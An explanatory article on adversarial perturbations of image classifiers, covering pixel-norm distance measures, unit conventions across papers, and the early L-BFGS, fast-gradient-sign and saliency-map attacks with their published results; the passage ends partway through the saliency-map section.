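# Pixel-level adversarial perturbations on image classifiers: how their size is measured, and why they are hard to carry out in the physical world

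## Images, classifiers and the distance between two images

An image classifier is a program that takes a digital image and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "panda" or "washer". An adversarial perturbation is a deliberate change to the image to make the classifier return a wrong label. In its classic form, it changes every pixel slightly, and a person looking at the altered image may not notice anything. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues described such images for neural networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) and called them adversarial examples.

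Early research assumed that the attacker gives the classifier an image file directly and so controls every pixel value. An attacker who has to fool the classifier through a camera has less control and, as Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) pointed out in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, cannot rely on fine changes to individual pixels. In both settings, researchers need to measure how small a perturbation is, and they have done so in several ways.

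### From pixels to a label

A digital colour image is a grid of pixels, each with three values, one each for red, green and blue. In the usual 8-bit format, each value is one of 256 whole-number levels, from 0 (none of that colour) to 255 (as much as the screen can show). An image of 224 × 224 pixels, a common input size for classifiers, has 50,176 pixels and therefore n = 150,528 values, which can be written as a vector x = (x₁, …, xₙ). Many papers divide every value by 255, so that values range from 0 to 1 and neighbouring levels are 1/255, or about 0.0039, apart. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) noted that an 8-bit file cannot store differences smaller than this, so a change of a third of a level is lost when the attacker saves the image.

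A classifier is a function f from such vectors to a set of labels {1, …, k}, where k is the number of labels in the dataset. MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, has 10 labels, and so does CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures. ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, has 1,000 in the version that most of this research uses.

A neural network first computes a raw score, called a logit, for every label. A function called softmax then turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1 and can be read as probabilities, and the network outputs the label with the highest probability. A perturbation can therefore greatly reduce the network's confidence without changing the label. For example, if the top label's probability falls from 0.95 to 0.55, that label still has the highest probability.

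To change the label deliberately, an attacker needs a measure of how wrong the network is. The usual one is the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label y:

J(x, y) = −log p(y | x)

The loss is about 0.1 if the network gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 if the probability is 0.01. Training adjusts the network's internal parameters, called weights, to lower the loss over many labelled images. An attacker leaves the weights unchanged and adjusts the pixels to raise the loss.

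Both procedures use the gradient. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image is a list of 150,528 numbers g₁, …, gₙ, one for each pixel value, and gᵢ is the rate at which the loss rises as xᵢ rises. Backpropagation, the algorithm that works backwards through the network from the loss, computes the whole list in one pass. If δᵢ is the amount that the attacker adds to value i, then for small changes

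J(x + δ, y) ≈ J(x, y) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

The attacker can give every δᵢ the same sign as its gᵢ, so that every term in the sum is positive. Suppose, for illustration, that the gᵢ have an average size of 0.001. Moving one value across its whole range, from 0 to 1, raises the loss by about 0.001. Moving all 150,528 values by 8 levels each, in the right directions, raises it by about 4.7, enough to reduce a probability of 0.9 to less than 0.01, although the approximation becomes less reliable as the changes grow. Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation of adversarial examples centres on this accumulation of tiny changes across very many dimensions. Random noise of the same size raises the loss far less, because its signs are unrelated to the gradient's and the terms mostly cancel.

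### Perturbations and attackers

The perturbation, δ, is the list of changes to the pixel values, and the altered image is x + δ. Pixel values range from 0 to 1 (or 0 to 255), so the values in x + δ must also stay within that range, a condition called the box constraint.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a model get it wrong. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, require that the altered image be close to the original image x by some chosen distance measure, and that the classifier label it incorrectly. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) uses much the same wording in its official taxonomy, which lists adversarial examples under "evasion attacks", meaning attacks on a model that has already been trained.

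An untargeted attack aims for any wrong label, while a targeted attack aims for a specific wrong label that the attacker chose beforehand. The difference matters most when there are many labels. On ImageNet, an untargeted attack may succeed by making the classifier label one breed of sled dog as another, which Kurakin and colleagues called an uninteresting mistake. Making it label a dog as an aeroplane takes a targeted attack. The change an image needs also depends on which label the attacker wants, so *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) reported separate results for a random target, the easiest target and the hardest.

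Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can compute the gradient exactly. NIST's definition also includes knowledge of the training data, but most experiments on images need only the architecture and the weights. A black-box attacker has no access to the weights, but may be able to submit images, read the scores or labels, and estimate from them how to change the pixels. According to NIST, recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. A black-box attacker can also use transfer, which means building an adversarial example against their own model and relying on it to fool the other model too. Many "gray-box" cases fall in between, such as when the attacker knows the architecture but not the weights.

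For cameras, the most important distinction is between digital and physical attacks. In a digital attack, the model receives the altered pixel values as a file. In a physical attack, the attacker alters something in the world, such as a printed page or a road sign, and the model receives a camera image of it. This distinction doesn't depend on how much the attacker knows about the model. In Kurakin and colleagues' main experiment, the attackers knew every weight of the classifier, but their images still had to work after being printed and photographed with a phone.

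### Norms

The usual way to put a number on the distance between x and x + δ is to take a norm of δ, that is, a single number for the size of the whole list. A family of them, the Lp norms, comes from one formula, in which p sets how strongly large individual changes count:

‖δ‖ₚ = (|δ₁|ᵖ + |δ₂|ᵖ + … + |δₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

These are the measures that appear in the literature on images:

- **L0** is the number of values that differ at all. It comes from a convention rather than from the formula, which has no meaning at p = 0. A change of one level costs as much as a change of 255, so an L0 limit restricts how many places the attacker touches and nothing else.
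- **L1** is |δ₁| + … + |δₙ|, the total amount of change. Ten values moved by one level cost the same as one value moved by ten.
- **L2** is √(δ₁² + … + δₙ²), the ordinary straight-line distance. Squaring makes large changes expensive: one value moved by ten levels costs as much as a hundred values moved by one.
- **L∞** is the largest |δᵢ|. Once one value has moved by a given amount, moving all the others by the same amount is free.
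- **Root-mean-square distance** is √((δ₁² + … + δₙ²)/n), which is L2 divided by √n. It gives a typical change per value and, unlike L2, does not grow merely because the image has more pixels.

The choice of norm affects the kind of perturbation an attack produces. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), which compares more than 100 attack implementations, orders the norms L0, L1, L2 and L∞ from sparse changes to dense ones. An L0 limit restricts how many values can change, so the attacker picks a few and changes them as much as necessary. An L∞ limit restricts only how much each value can change, so the attacker can change every value that helps.

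All the images within a given distance of x form a norm ball, which for L∞ is a box. If the limit is 8 levels, each value can take 17 settings (8 up, 8 down, or unchanged), or fewer if it is close to 0 or 255. For an image with 150,528 values, the box therefore contains up to 17^150,528 images. The attacker needs the classifier to mislabel one of them.

Norms on pixel values became the standard measure of perturbation size early. Of the 32 papers on adversarial attacks that Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) reviewed in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, 27 used these norms. A small norm does not necessarily mean that people will fail to see the change, and Carlini and Wagner declined to say which norm best matches what people notice.

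### Three changes to one image

A worked example shows how much depends on the norm. Take a 224 × 224 colour image and alter it in three ways:

- The attacker moves every value in the image by 8 levels, up or down.
- The attacker turns a single black pixel white, so that its three values go from 0 to 255.
- The attacker picks a square of 50 × 50 pixels and moves each of its 7,500 values by 100 levels.

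The first is a whole-image perturbation, which can change any pixel, including the background. Here the changes are slight. The square is a localized perturbation, which stays inside a region or an object and is usually large and visible there.

In each case, all the altered values change by the same amount. Sen and colleagues note that if s values each change by a, the Lp norm is a · s^(1/p). On the 0-to-1 scale, a is 8/255 and s is 150,528 for the whole image, so the L2 norm is √150,528 × 8/255, or about 12.2. For the single pixel, the L2 norm is √3, or about 1.7. For the square, it is √7,500 × 100/255, or about 34.

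| | Whole image, 8 levels | One pixel, black to white | 50 × 50 square, 100 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 (values changed) | 150,528 | 3 | 7,500 |
| L1 | 4,722 | 3 | 2,941 |
| L2 | 12.2 | 1.7 | 34.0 |
| Root-mean-square | 0.031 | 0.0045 | 0.088 |
| L∞ | 0.031 | 1 | 0.39 |

Under L0 and L1, the single-pixel change is the smallest, the square is in the middle, and the whole-image change is the largest. Under L∞ the order is reversed, and the single white pixel is as large as any change can be. Under L2 the single pixel is again the smallest, but the square is larger than the whole-image change.

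A limit of L∞ = 8/255 lets the attacker change every pixel by 8 levels but forbids a single white dot, while a limit of L2 = 5 allows the dot but forbids both the whole-image change and the square. L2 also doesn't distinguish a change spread across the image from one concentrated in a small area. If the attacker reduces the square's change from 100 levels to about 36, its L2 norm equals that of the whole-image change, although the square is a visible patch a quarter of the picture's width and the whole-image change is faint.

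### The smallest change, or the most damage within a limit

With a distance in hand, an attacker can set up the search in two ways. The first is the minimum-distance problem:

minimise ‖δ‖ₚ, subject to f(x + δ) ≠ y and 0 ≤ x + δ ≤ 1

For a targeted attack the condition f(x + δ) = t replaces the first constraint, where t is the chosen label. Szegedy and colleagues posed their problem in this targeted form, with L2 as the norm. The second way fixes a budget ε, the largest distance that the attacker may use, and asks for as much damage as possible within it:

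maximise J(x + δ, y), subject to ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε and 0 ≤ x + δ ≤ 1

A minimum-distance attack stops as soon as the label flips, so its adversarial example lies just past the boundary between two labels, and the network has little confidence in its wrong answer. A fixed-budget attack uses all the change it is allowed, so its adversarial example often lies well past the boundary.

Minimum-distance and fixed-budget attacks also produce different statistics. A minimum-distance attack yields a distance for each image, and papers report the mean or median. A fixed-budget attack yields a success or failure for each image, and papers report the success rate at ε. If d(x) is the distance that a minimum-distance attack needed for image x, its success rate at any budget ε is the share of images with d(x) ≤ ε, and the median distance is the budget at which half of the attacks succeed. The distances cannot be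 recovered from a success rate at a single ε. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021) counts it as an advantage of the minimum-distance approach that the researcher can choose the budget after running the attack.

Which of two classifiers looks safer can depend on the perturbation budget ε, as an invented example shows. Suppose that the smallest L∞ distance at which an attacker can fool classifier A is 2 levels on four images out of ten and 12 levels on the other six, while for classifier B it is 6 levels on all ten. At a budget of 4 levels, the attacker fools A on 40% of the images and B on none, so B looks safer. At a budget of 8 levels, the attacker still fools A on only 40% but fools B on every image, so A looks safer. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) reports that 12 of 22 papers on the subject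 at three leading conferences in 2019 and 2020 gave results for only one budget, and that such comparisons can change even when ε moves slightly. It recommends plotting the whole curve of accuracy against ε.

Finding the true smallest perturbation for a neural network is a hard problem with many local solutions, so in practice every attack returns an approximation. The distance it finds is an upper bound, and a smaller perturbation may exist. Cinà and colleagues therefore ran all their attacks on each image and took the smallest distance that any of them achieved as the best available estimate. A failed attack does not prove that the classifier is safe within the budget, because a better attack might succeed.

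A norm and a budget together determine which perturbations the attacker may use. *RobustBench* (2020), a standardized test of classifiers, defines the threat model as this set of perturbations. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) uses the term more broadly, to cover the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. It recommends that researchers state all three and justify any Lp limit they impose. Such a limit needs justifying because the mathematics does not make 8/255 the right budget, and an attacker who can alter the image file can exceed it.

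### Units

Distances from different papers often look comparable when they are not, most commonly because the papers use different pixel scales. Kurakin and colleagues kept pixel values as whole numbers from 0 to 255 and tested ε from 2 to 128 levels. Athalye and colleagues used a 0-to-1 scale, on which their L∞ limit of 0.031 is about 8 levels. Dividing by 255 converts an L1, L2 or L∞ distance from the 0-to-255 scale to the 0-to-1 scale. L0 needs no such conversion, but it can count either pixels or colour values. Carlini and Wagner counted pixels, so a pixel counts once however many of its three colour values change. By their count, the white dot above has an L0 distance of 1, rather than the 3 given in the table.

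Some papers set L2 and L∞ limits that are very different numbers, even on the same pixel scale. *Generative Adversarial Perturbations* (2017) sets limits of 2,000 for L2 and 10 for L∞ on the 0-to-255 scale, or about 7.8 and 0.039 on the 0-to-1 scale. On the 0-to-255 scale, the whole-image change in the worked example has an L∞ size of 8, which is within the limit, and an L2 size of about 3,100, which exceeds it.

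Comparing L2 distances also requires checking whether each paper reports the total or an average per value. Szegedy and colleagues reported root-mean-square distance. Multiplying this by √n, where n is the number of values in the image, gives the total L2 distance. A root-mean-square distance of 0.1 is therefore a total of 2.8 for an MNIST digit, which has 784 values, and 38.8 for a 224 × 224 colour image.

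The names papers give these distances do not reliably show how they were calculated. Carlini and Wagner call L2 the "root-mean-square" distance although they do not divide by n. Athalye and colleagues report an L2 limit of 0.005 and describe it as root-mean-square distortion "normalized by the total number of pixels". If the limit is a root-mean-square value, it allows a total L2 distance of about 1.9 on a 224 × 224 colour image, slightly more than changing one pixel from black to white. If it is literally the total divided by the number of pixels, it would allow 251 out of a possible 388, enough to wipe out the picture, so they cannot have meant that.

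*Simple iterative method for generating targeted universal adversarial perturbations* (2019) uses another convention. It gives the L2 norm of the perturbation as a fraction of the L2 norm of an average image, which it reports as 7,381 for CIFAR-10 and 50,135 for ImageNet on the 0-to-255 scale. The same fraction therefore corresponds to an L2 norm nearly seven times as large on ImageNet as on CIFAR-10.

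Perturbation sizes are hardest to convert to levels when a researcher measured them after preparing the image for a particular network. The best-known picture in the 2014 paper by Goodfellow and colleagues carries the label ε = 0.007. This is one level on the scale that the network, GoogLeNet, uses for pixel values, but it would be nearly two levels on the 0-to-1 scale. The same paper uses ε = 0.1 for CIFAR-10 images that were prepared differently, so that their values had a standard deviation of roughly 0.5. To convert that perturbation size to levels, a reader needs the code that prepared the images.

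## 2013–2014: Small changes to every pixel that alter the label

A network that labels photographs accurately ought to give two nearly identical photographs the same label. Before testing this expectation, Szegedy and colleagues stated that every altered version within some small distance of a training image should still get a high probability for the correct label, because a change too small to see does not change what kind of object the image shows. Goodfellow and colleagues later added that a classifier should not respond to changes too small for an 8-bit file to store.

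In 2013, two groups that had started from quite different problems published attacks that used a classifier's gradient to fool it.

### Spam filters and malicious PDFs

One group worked in computer security, where spammers had long reworded their messages to get past filters. From 2004, researchers showed that a few well-chosen word changes could fool a linear filter, which adds up a weight for each word. Biggio and Roli (2017), who tell this history in *Wild Patterns*, recall a growing belief that nonlinear classifiers would be harder to fool. In 2013, Šrndić and Laskov tried the most aggressive attack they could think of on a nonlinear detector of malicious PDF files, and only 0.025% of the malicious files got through. Biggio and his co-authors suspected that the attack was too crude, because it suited linear classifiers and did not use the nonlinear detector's gradient.

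Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013) presented an attack that did use it, in *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time*, at a conference in Prague that September, about three months before Szegedy and colleagues released their paper. Their classifier computes a score g(x), which is positive for malicious inputs and negative for harmless ones. The attacker starts from a malicious input x⁰ and solves

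minimise g(x), subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max

where d is a distance and d_max is the budget. The algorithm takes a small step in the direction that lowers g fastest. If the step goes beyond the budget, the algorithm moves the input back to the edge of the permitted region, and it stops when the score no longer falls. The attack uses the whole budget on purpose, because a defender can catch an input that only just crosses the boundary by shifting the threshold slightly.

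They first demonstrated the attack on MNIST digits, using a linear support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that separates two classes with the widest possible margin. They limited the L1 distance, the sum of the absolute changes to all pixels, to 5,000 grey levels, about as much as turning 20 of the 784 pixels from black to white. After 500 steps of 10 levels each, the SVM labelled a "3" as a "7", although the altered digit looked only slightly like a 7.

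The PDF experiment was closer to a real attack. The detectors counted about 100 keywords in each file, and the attacker could add keywords but not remove them. When a linear SVM was set to wrongly flag 0.5% of harmless files, adding 5 to 10 keywords got almost every malicious file past it. Biggio and colleagues then repeated the attack without access to the detector's weights. They trained a substitute on only 100 files and altered files to evade it, and those files evaded the original detector nearly as often as in the first attack. Biggio and Roli count this as the first experiment to show transfer, at least between two classifiers of the same type. The plain version of the attack worked less well on neural networks, because their score was nearly flat in places and the gradient was little help in choosing keywords. Adding a term that pulled the file towards known harmless files largely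 solved that problem.

### The search for the smallest change

Szegedy and colleagues wanted to understand what networks learn. According to Biggio and Roli, they looked for the smallest changes that would alter an image's label. These changes were almost invisible, although Biggio and Roli say the team had expected something meaningful, such as a different background or a change in the object's shape.

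They posed the minimum-distance problem in its targeted form, with t as the chosen wrong label:

minimise ‖δ‖₂, subject to f(x + δ) = t and 0 ≤ x + δ ≤ 1

The box constraint is easy to enforce, but the condition on the label is harder to handle. As the pixels change, the label stays the same and then suddenly switches, so it gives an optimisation algorithm no slope to follow. Szegedy and colleagues therefore replaced the condition with a penalty:

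minimise c‖δ‖₂ + J(x + δ, t), subject to 0 ≤ x + δ ≤ 1

Here J(x + δ, t) is the cross-entropy loss for the wrong label, which falls smoothly as the network gives t a higher probability. The number c sets the price of distance. The attack then runs as follows:

1. The attacker picks a value of c.
2. Backpropagation gives the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value.
3. An algorithm called L-BFGS uses this gradient, together with several earlier ones, to estimate how the function curves and choose the next change to the image. The version that Szegedy and colleagues used also keeps every pixel value within its range.
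4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the total stops falling, and the attacker checks whether the network now returns t.
5. The attacker tries other values of c, a procedure called a line search, to find the smallest perturbation that works.

If c is low, distance has little weight and the perturbation is larger than necessary. If c is too high, the perturbation shrinks until the label no longer changes. Szegedy and colleagues describe their search as one for the minimum c, but in their formula c multiplies the distance, so the smallest perturbation comes from the largest c that still produces t. The method would find the exact answer only if the loss were convex (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point), which a neural network's loss is not.

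### How small the changes were

The method found an adversarial example for every image tested. It made AlexNet, an early and influential ImageNet classifier, label a wide variety of pictures as ostriches. The average distortion over 64 images was 0.0065. If this is a root-mean-square distance on the 0-to-1 scale, as in the MNIST experiments, a typical pixel value changed by less than two levels out of 255.

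"Intriguing properties of neural networks" also reports the average distortion needed to bring the accuracy of six MNIST classifiers down to 0%. It ranged from 0.058, for a network with two hidden layers, to 0.14, for a linear classifier trained to keep its weights unusually small. These changes, about 15 to 36 levels per pixel, are many times larger than on AlexNet, but an MNIST digit has far fewer pixels. Multiplying by √n, where n is the number of pixel values in the image, gives total L2 distances of 1.6 to 3.9 on MNIST and about 2.5 for a 224 × 224 colour image. The totals are therefore similar, and the change per pixel is smaller in the colour image because it is spread over more pixels.

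Bell (2024) repeated the method in a doctoral dissertation, *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning*. For one of the MNIST networks, he found an average distortion of 0.089 over 900 examples, compared with the 0.065 reported by Szegedy and colleagues. For VGG16, a later ImageNet classifier, the average was 0.0107 over 112 images. Both averages are higher than the 2013 ones, but the changes are still small.

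Random noise had to be much larger than adversarial changes to cause errors. Szegedy and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 to MNIST digits, on a scale where 1 is the full range from black to white. People could hardly read the digits, yet accuracy was still 51%. Adversarial changes of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to 0%. The 0% follows from the method, which searches for a change until it fools the network on every image, so the main finding is how much smaller the adversarial changes were than the noise. Noise closer in size to the adversarial changes gives a fairer comparison. With a standard deviation of 0.1, it caused no errors in either of the two ordinary networks with hidden layers, and at 0.3 it caused errors on at most 5% of images.

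### Fooling a network the attack was not built for

Szegedy and colleagues then tested each classifier on the adversarial examples made for the other five. The table gives the percentage of images that each classifier misclassified. Three classifiers are linear and differ in weight decay, a training penalty that keeps weights small. Two are networks with two hidden layers, one with 100 units per layer and the other with 200. The last is built on an autoencoder, a network first trained to reconstruct its input.

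| Examples made for | Linear, weak decay | Linear, medium decay | Linear, strong decay | 100-100 network | 200-200 network | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Unaltered images) | 6.7 | 10 | 21.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Linear, weak decay | 100 | 11.7 | 22.7 | 2 | 3.9 | 2.7 |
| Linear, medium decay | 87.1 | 100 | 35.2 | 35.9 | 27.3 | 9.8 |
| Linear, strong decay | 71.9 | 76.2 | 100 | 48.1 | 47 | 34.4 |
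| 100-100 network | 28.9 | 13.7 | 21.1 | 100 | 6.6 | 2 |
| 200-200 network | 38.2 | 14 | 23.8 | 20.3 | 100 | 2.7 |
| Autoencoder | 23.4 | 16 | 24.8 | 9.4 | 6.6 | 100 |

Szegedy and colleagues concluded that adversarial examples tend to stay hard for other models, but many of these error rates are low. Of the 30 rates for examples made for a different classifier, 19 are below 25% and only three are above 50%. Among the three classifiers with hidden layers, five of the six rates are below 10%. The attack also explains little of some of the higher rates. The linear classifier with strong decay already misclassified 21.2% of unaltered images, and four of the five sets of examples made for other classifiers raised its error by less than four percentage points or not at all. The examples that transferred best were made for that same linear classifier, and they also had the largest distortion, 0.14.

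In a further experiment, the researchers split the MNIST training images into two halves and trained networks on each. Adversarial examples made for a network trained on one half caused error rates of 5% to 8% in a network trained on the other half, compared with just over 2% for random noise of the same size. When they enlarged the perturbations from about 0.06 to 0.1, the error rates rose to between 22% and 50%, while noise of that size caused less than 3%. The smallest perturbation that changes one network's label is often too small to change another's, so an attacker who wants to fool both needs a larger one.

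Szegedy and colleagues had no firm explanation for these findings. They suggested that adversarial examples might occupy tiny "pockets" that ordinary test images almost never fall into but that lie close to every image, much as rational numbers lie arbitrarily close to every real number.

They also calculated how much each layer of AlexNet could magnify a difference between two inputs. Their upper limits for the eight layers range from 2.75 to 11 and multiply to nearly 800,000, leaving aside the network's normalization steps. Small enough limits would rule out adversarial examples but, as they pointed out, large limits don't prove that such examples exist.

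### The linear explanation

In December 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions. When a linear function has many inputs, small changes to each can add up to a large change in the output. This explanation did not require adversarial examples to lie in isolated pockets of the input space.

Take a linear classifier with the score w·x + b = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b, which chooses between two labels by the sign of the score. Adding δ to the image changes the score by

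w·δ = w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + … + wₙδₙ

Suppose that each δᵢ may be at most ε in size, which is an L∞ budget. Then no term can exceed ε|wᵢ|, and it reaches that value when δᵢ has the same sign as wᵢ. The most effective perturbation is therefore δ = ε·sign(w), and it shifts the score by

ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = εmn

where m is the average size of a weight. To lower the score instead, the attacker reverses every sign. The budget ε doesn't depend on the number of pixels, but the shift contains a term for each of them.

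By the same calculation, random noise has a much smaller effect. If each δᵢ is +ε or −ε at random, the typical size of the sum is ε√(w₁² + … + wₙ²). When all the weights are equally large, the chosen signs change the sum √n times as much as random ones. That is 28 times for an MNIST digit and 388 times for a 224 × 224 colour image.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks, though nonlinear, behave almost linearly because their designers make them easy to train. Many networks use units that are linear over large parts of their range, and designers tune other kinds of unit to stay mostly in their linear range. To test the idea, they increased ε step by step along one direction for a single MNIST image. The logits changed almost linearly with ε, and the wrong label persisted over a wide range of values. This counts against the idea that adversarial examples lie in scattered pockets,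 since a slightly longer step would then often bring the correct label back.

### The fast gradient sign method

If a network is roughly linear around an image, the gradient of its loss can take the place of w. This gives the fast gradient sign method:

δ = ε·sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

where ∇ₓJ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. The attacker runs the network once, backpropagates once, keeps only the sign of each number in the gradient, and moves every pixel value by ε in that direction. L-BFGS needs many gradients for each image, and this method needs one. It is an untargeted attack with a fixed budget.

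| Dataset and model | ε | Error rate | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, linear softmax classifier | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| MNIST, maxout network | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional maxout network | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

Each unit in a maxout network outputs the largest of several linear functions. The network's confidence on these images shows that the attack often pushed them well past the decision boundary.

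The MNIST budget of 0.25 is 64 levels out of 255, a change that people can easily see. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that a classifier should tolerate changes of this size, as human readers do, because each MNIST pixel in effect records only "ink" or "no ink". Their example of an invisible change was the GoogLeNet picture with ε = 0.007. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) describes the network labelling a panda as a gibbon in this example. This is only one picture, whereas the high error rates above come from small images and larger budgets.

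The clearest support for the linear account came from a linear classifier, logistic regression, trained to tell 3s from 7s. For this model, the method finds the most damaging perturbation within the budget. At ε = 0.25, the error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. Goodfellow and colleagues also tested a radial basis function (RBF) network, which responds strongly only to inputs close to a stored centre. It misclassified 55.4% of the adversarial images, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%.

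Goodfellow and colleagues also used the linear account to explain transfer. A perturbation fools a second model if it is large enough and points even roughly along that model's gradient, and models trained on the same task tend to learn similar weights. The team made adversarial examples for a maxout network and gave them to a linear softmax classifier and an RBF network. When the softmax classifier and the maxout network were both wrong, they chose the same label 84.6% of the time. When the RBF network and the maxout network were both wrong, they agreed only 54.3% of the time. The team acknowledged that their hypothesis did not explain all the mistakes that the models shared.

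Because the method takes so little computation, they could also generate new adversarial examples throughout training and teach the network to label them correctly. This reduced a maxout network's error rate on such images from 89.4% to 17.9%. That test used the same one-step attack as the training, and researchers later built stronger attacks that take many steps.

### Disputes over the linear explanation

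Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, challenged the claim that more pixels make a classifier more vulnerable. The original score w·x is also a sum over all the pixels, and if it grows as fast as the attacker's shift, the attacker gains nothing from a larger image. They enlarged the MNIST 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels and trained a linear SVM on each version. Fooling the SVM on 99% of the digits required an L2 distance of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. Dividing by the square root of the number of pixels gives about 0.16 per pixel in both cases, so the larger images were no easier to attack.

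Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) defended a weaker version of the claim in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*. They noted that designers usually start training with random weights whose typical size is proportional to 1/√n, which keeps the signals in the network from growing with the number of inputs, n. The combined size of n such weights therefore grows as √n rather than n. They proved that this holds before training for almost all the standard network designs of the time, and in their experiments the pattern persisted after training. It weakened and eventually disappeared as they penalised large gradients more strongly.

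These results differ mainly because w·x doesn't always grow with the image. When the weights are random and independent, the terms of w·x partly cancel, so as the image grows, w·x stays about the same size while the attacker's shift increases. Tanay and Griffin's SVM had weights that resembled the average image of a 3 minus the average image of a 7, and the enlarged digits were smoothed copies of the small ones, so w·x grew along with the shift. So the number of pixels alone doesn't determine how vulnerable a classifier is.

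Tanay and Griffin also built a linear problem with no adversarial examples. Each image was random noise on the left and either all black or all white on the right. The SVM learned to ignore the noise and weigh the right half evenly. An attacker could reach its boundary only by turning the right half grey, which a person would also see as halfway between the two classes. Linear behaviour is therefore not enough to produce adversarial examples. They proposed that real images fill only a thin part of the space of possible images, and that a boundary can separate the training images correctly but be tilted so that it passes very close to them, in directions in which real images hardly vary.

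More recent explanations address why networks are sensitive in particular directions. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that a major cause may be superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap. In small artificial models, changing the amount of superposition changed how robust the models were. In ResNet18, a standard image classifier, they tested only the reverse and found that training for robustness changed the superposition. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) accepts that linearity makes gradient attacks possible but attributes the sensitive directions to how features overlap. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) says there is still no consensus on why adversarial examples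 exist.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that the straight-line approximation closely predicted the damage from attacks. Adding up many small effects therefore describes how the attack works, but it doesn't explain why training produces networks with such large gradients.

### Control over every pixel

Szegedy et al. and Goodfellow et al. limited the size of δ and, in the L-BFGS attack, kept the pixel values within range. They did not limit where the changes could go. The gradient has an entry for every pixel, so in a photograph of a panda, the fast gradient sign method changes the background pixels by the same ε as the pixels on the animal. Both groups studied only digital attacks, in which the network receives exactly the values that the attacker chose. Researchers first tested printed images in 2016.

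An attacker who cannot alter the background can restrict the search to the object's pixels. Biggio and Roli describe a simple way to do this with the box constraint, by setting both limits for each background pixel to its original value. For a linear classifier, this removes every background term from the sum |w₁| + … + |wₙ|. If the weights have the same magnitude across the picture and the object fills a quarter of it, the attacker needs an ε four times as large to shift the score by the same amount.

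## 2015–2017: Attacks built for different distances

Szegedy and colleagues had searched for perturbations with a small L2 distance, and the fast gradient sign method changed pixels by as much as a fixed L∞ limit allowed. Over the next three years, researchers built separate attacks for L0, L2 and L∞, mostly competing to find smaller perturbations than earlier attacks had. The L0 attacks left scattered bright dots on the image, while the L∞ attacks left a faint texture across all of it.

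The success rates below were measured on classifiers from the same years, so they do not describe current models. Researchers still use several of the methods to test classifiers.

### One boundary, three nearest points

A linear classifier with four inputs shows why the norm matters. Suppose that its score is 3x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + b, that an image scores 1, and that the label changes when the score falls to 0.

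Under L∞, only the largest change counts, so the attacker lowers all four inputs by 1/7, which lowers the score by (3 + 2 + 1 + 1)/7 = 1. Under L2, the attacker lowers each input in proportion to its weight, by 3/15, 2/15, 1/15 and 1/15. The length of this change is 1/√15, or about 0.26. Under L0, only the number of altered inputs counts, so the attacker lowers x₁ alone, and 1/3 is enough.

| Norm the attacker minimises | Amounts subtracted from x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄ | L0 | L2 | L∞ |
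|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 0.143, 0.143, 0.143, 0.143 | 4 | 0.286 | 0.143 |
| L2 | 0.2, 0.133, 0.067, 0.067 | 4 | 0.258 | 0.2 |
| L0 | 0.333, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0.333 | 0.333 |

The nearest point on the boundary is therefore different for each of the three norms, and each perturbation is the smallest only by its own norm. Lowering x₂ by 1/2 would also work, with the same L0 distance as lowering x₁ by 1/3. The box constraint can rule out either option. For example, a pixel value of 0.2 cannot fall by 1/3.

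The smallest L2 distance is the score divided by the L2 norm of the weights (√15), and the smallest L∞ distance is the score divided by their L1 norm (7). Unlike these weights, a neural network's gradient changes with the image, so most of the new attacks recalculated it after every step.

### L0: the saliency-map attack

In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015), Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues set out to alter as few pixels as possible. They thought this would also help attackers with inputs such as malware files, which are harder to alter than images.

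Their attack is targeted. It calculates how fast the network's output for every label changes as each pixel gets brighter. A pixel is useful if brightening it raises the output Fₜ for the target label t and lowers the total for all the other labels. For such a pixel, the attack calculates

S(i) = (∂Fₜ/∂xᵢ) × |sum of ∂Fⱼ/∂xᵢ over all other labels j|

and it gives every other pixel a score of 0. The scores for all the pixels form a saliency map.

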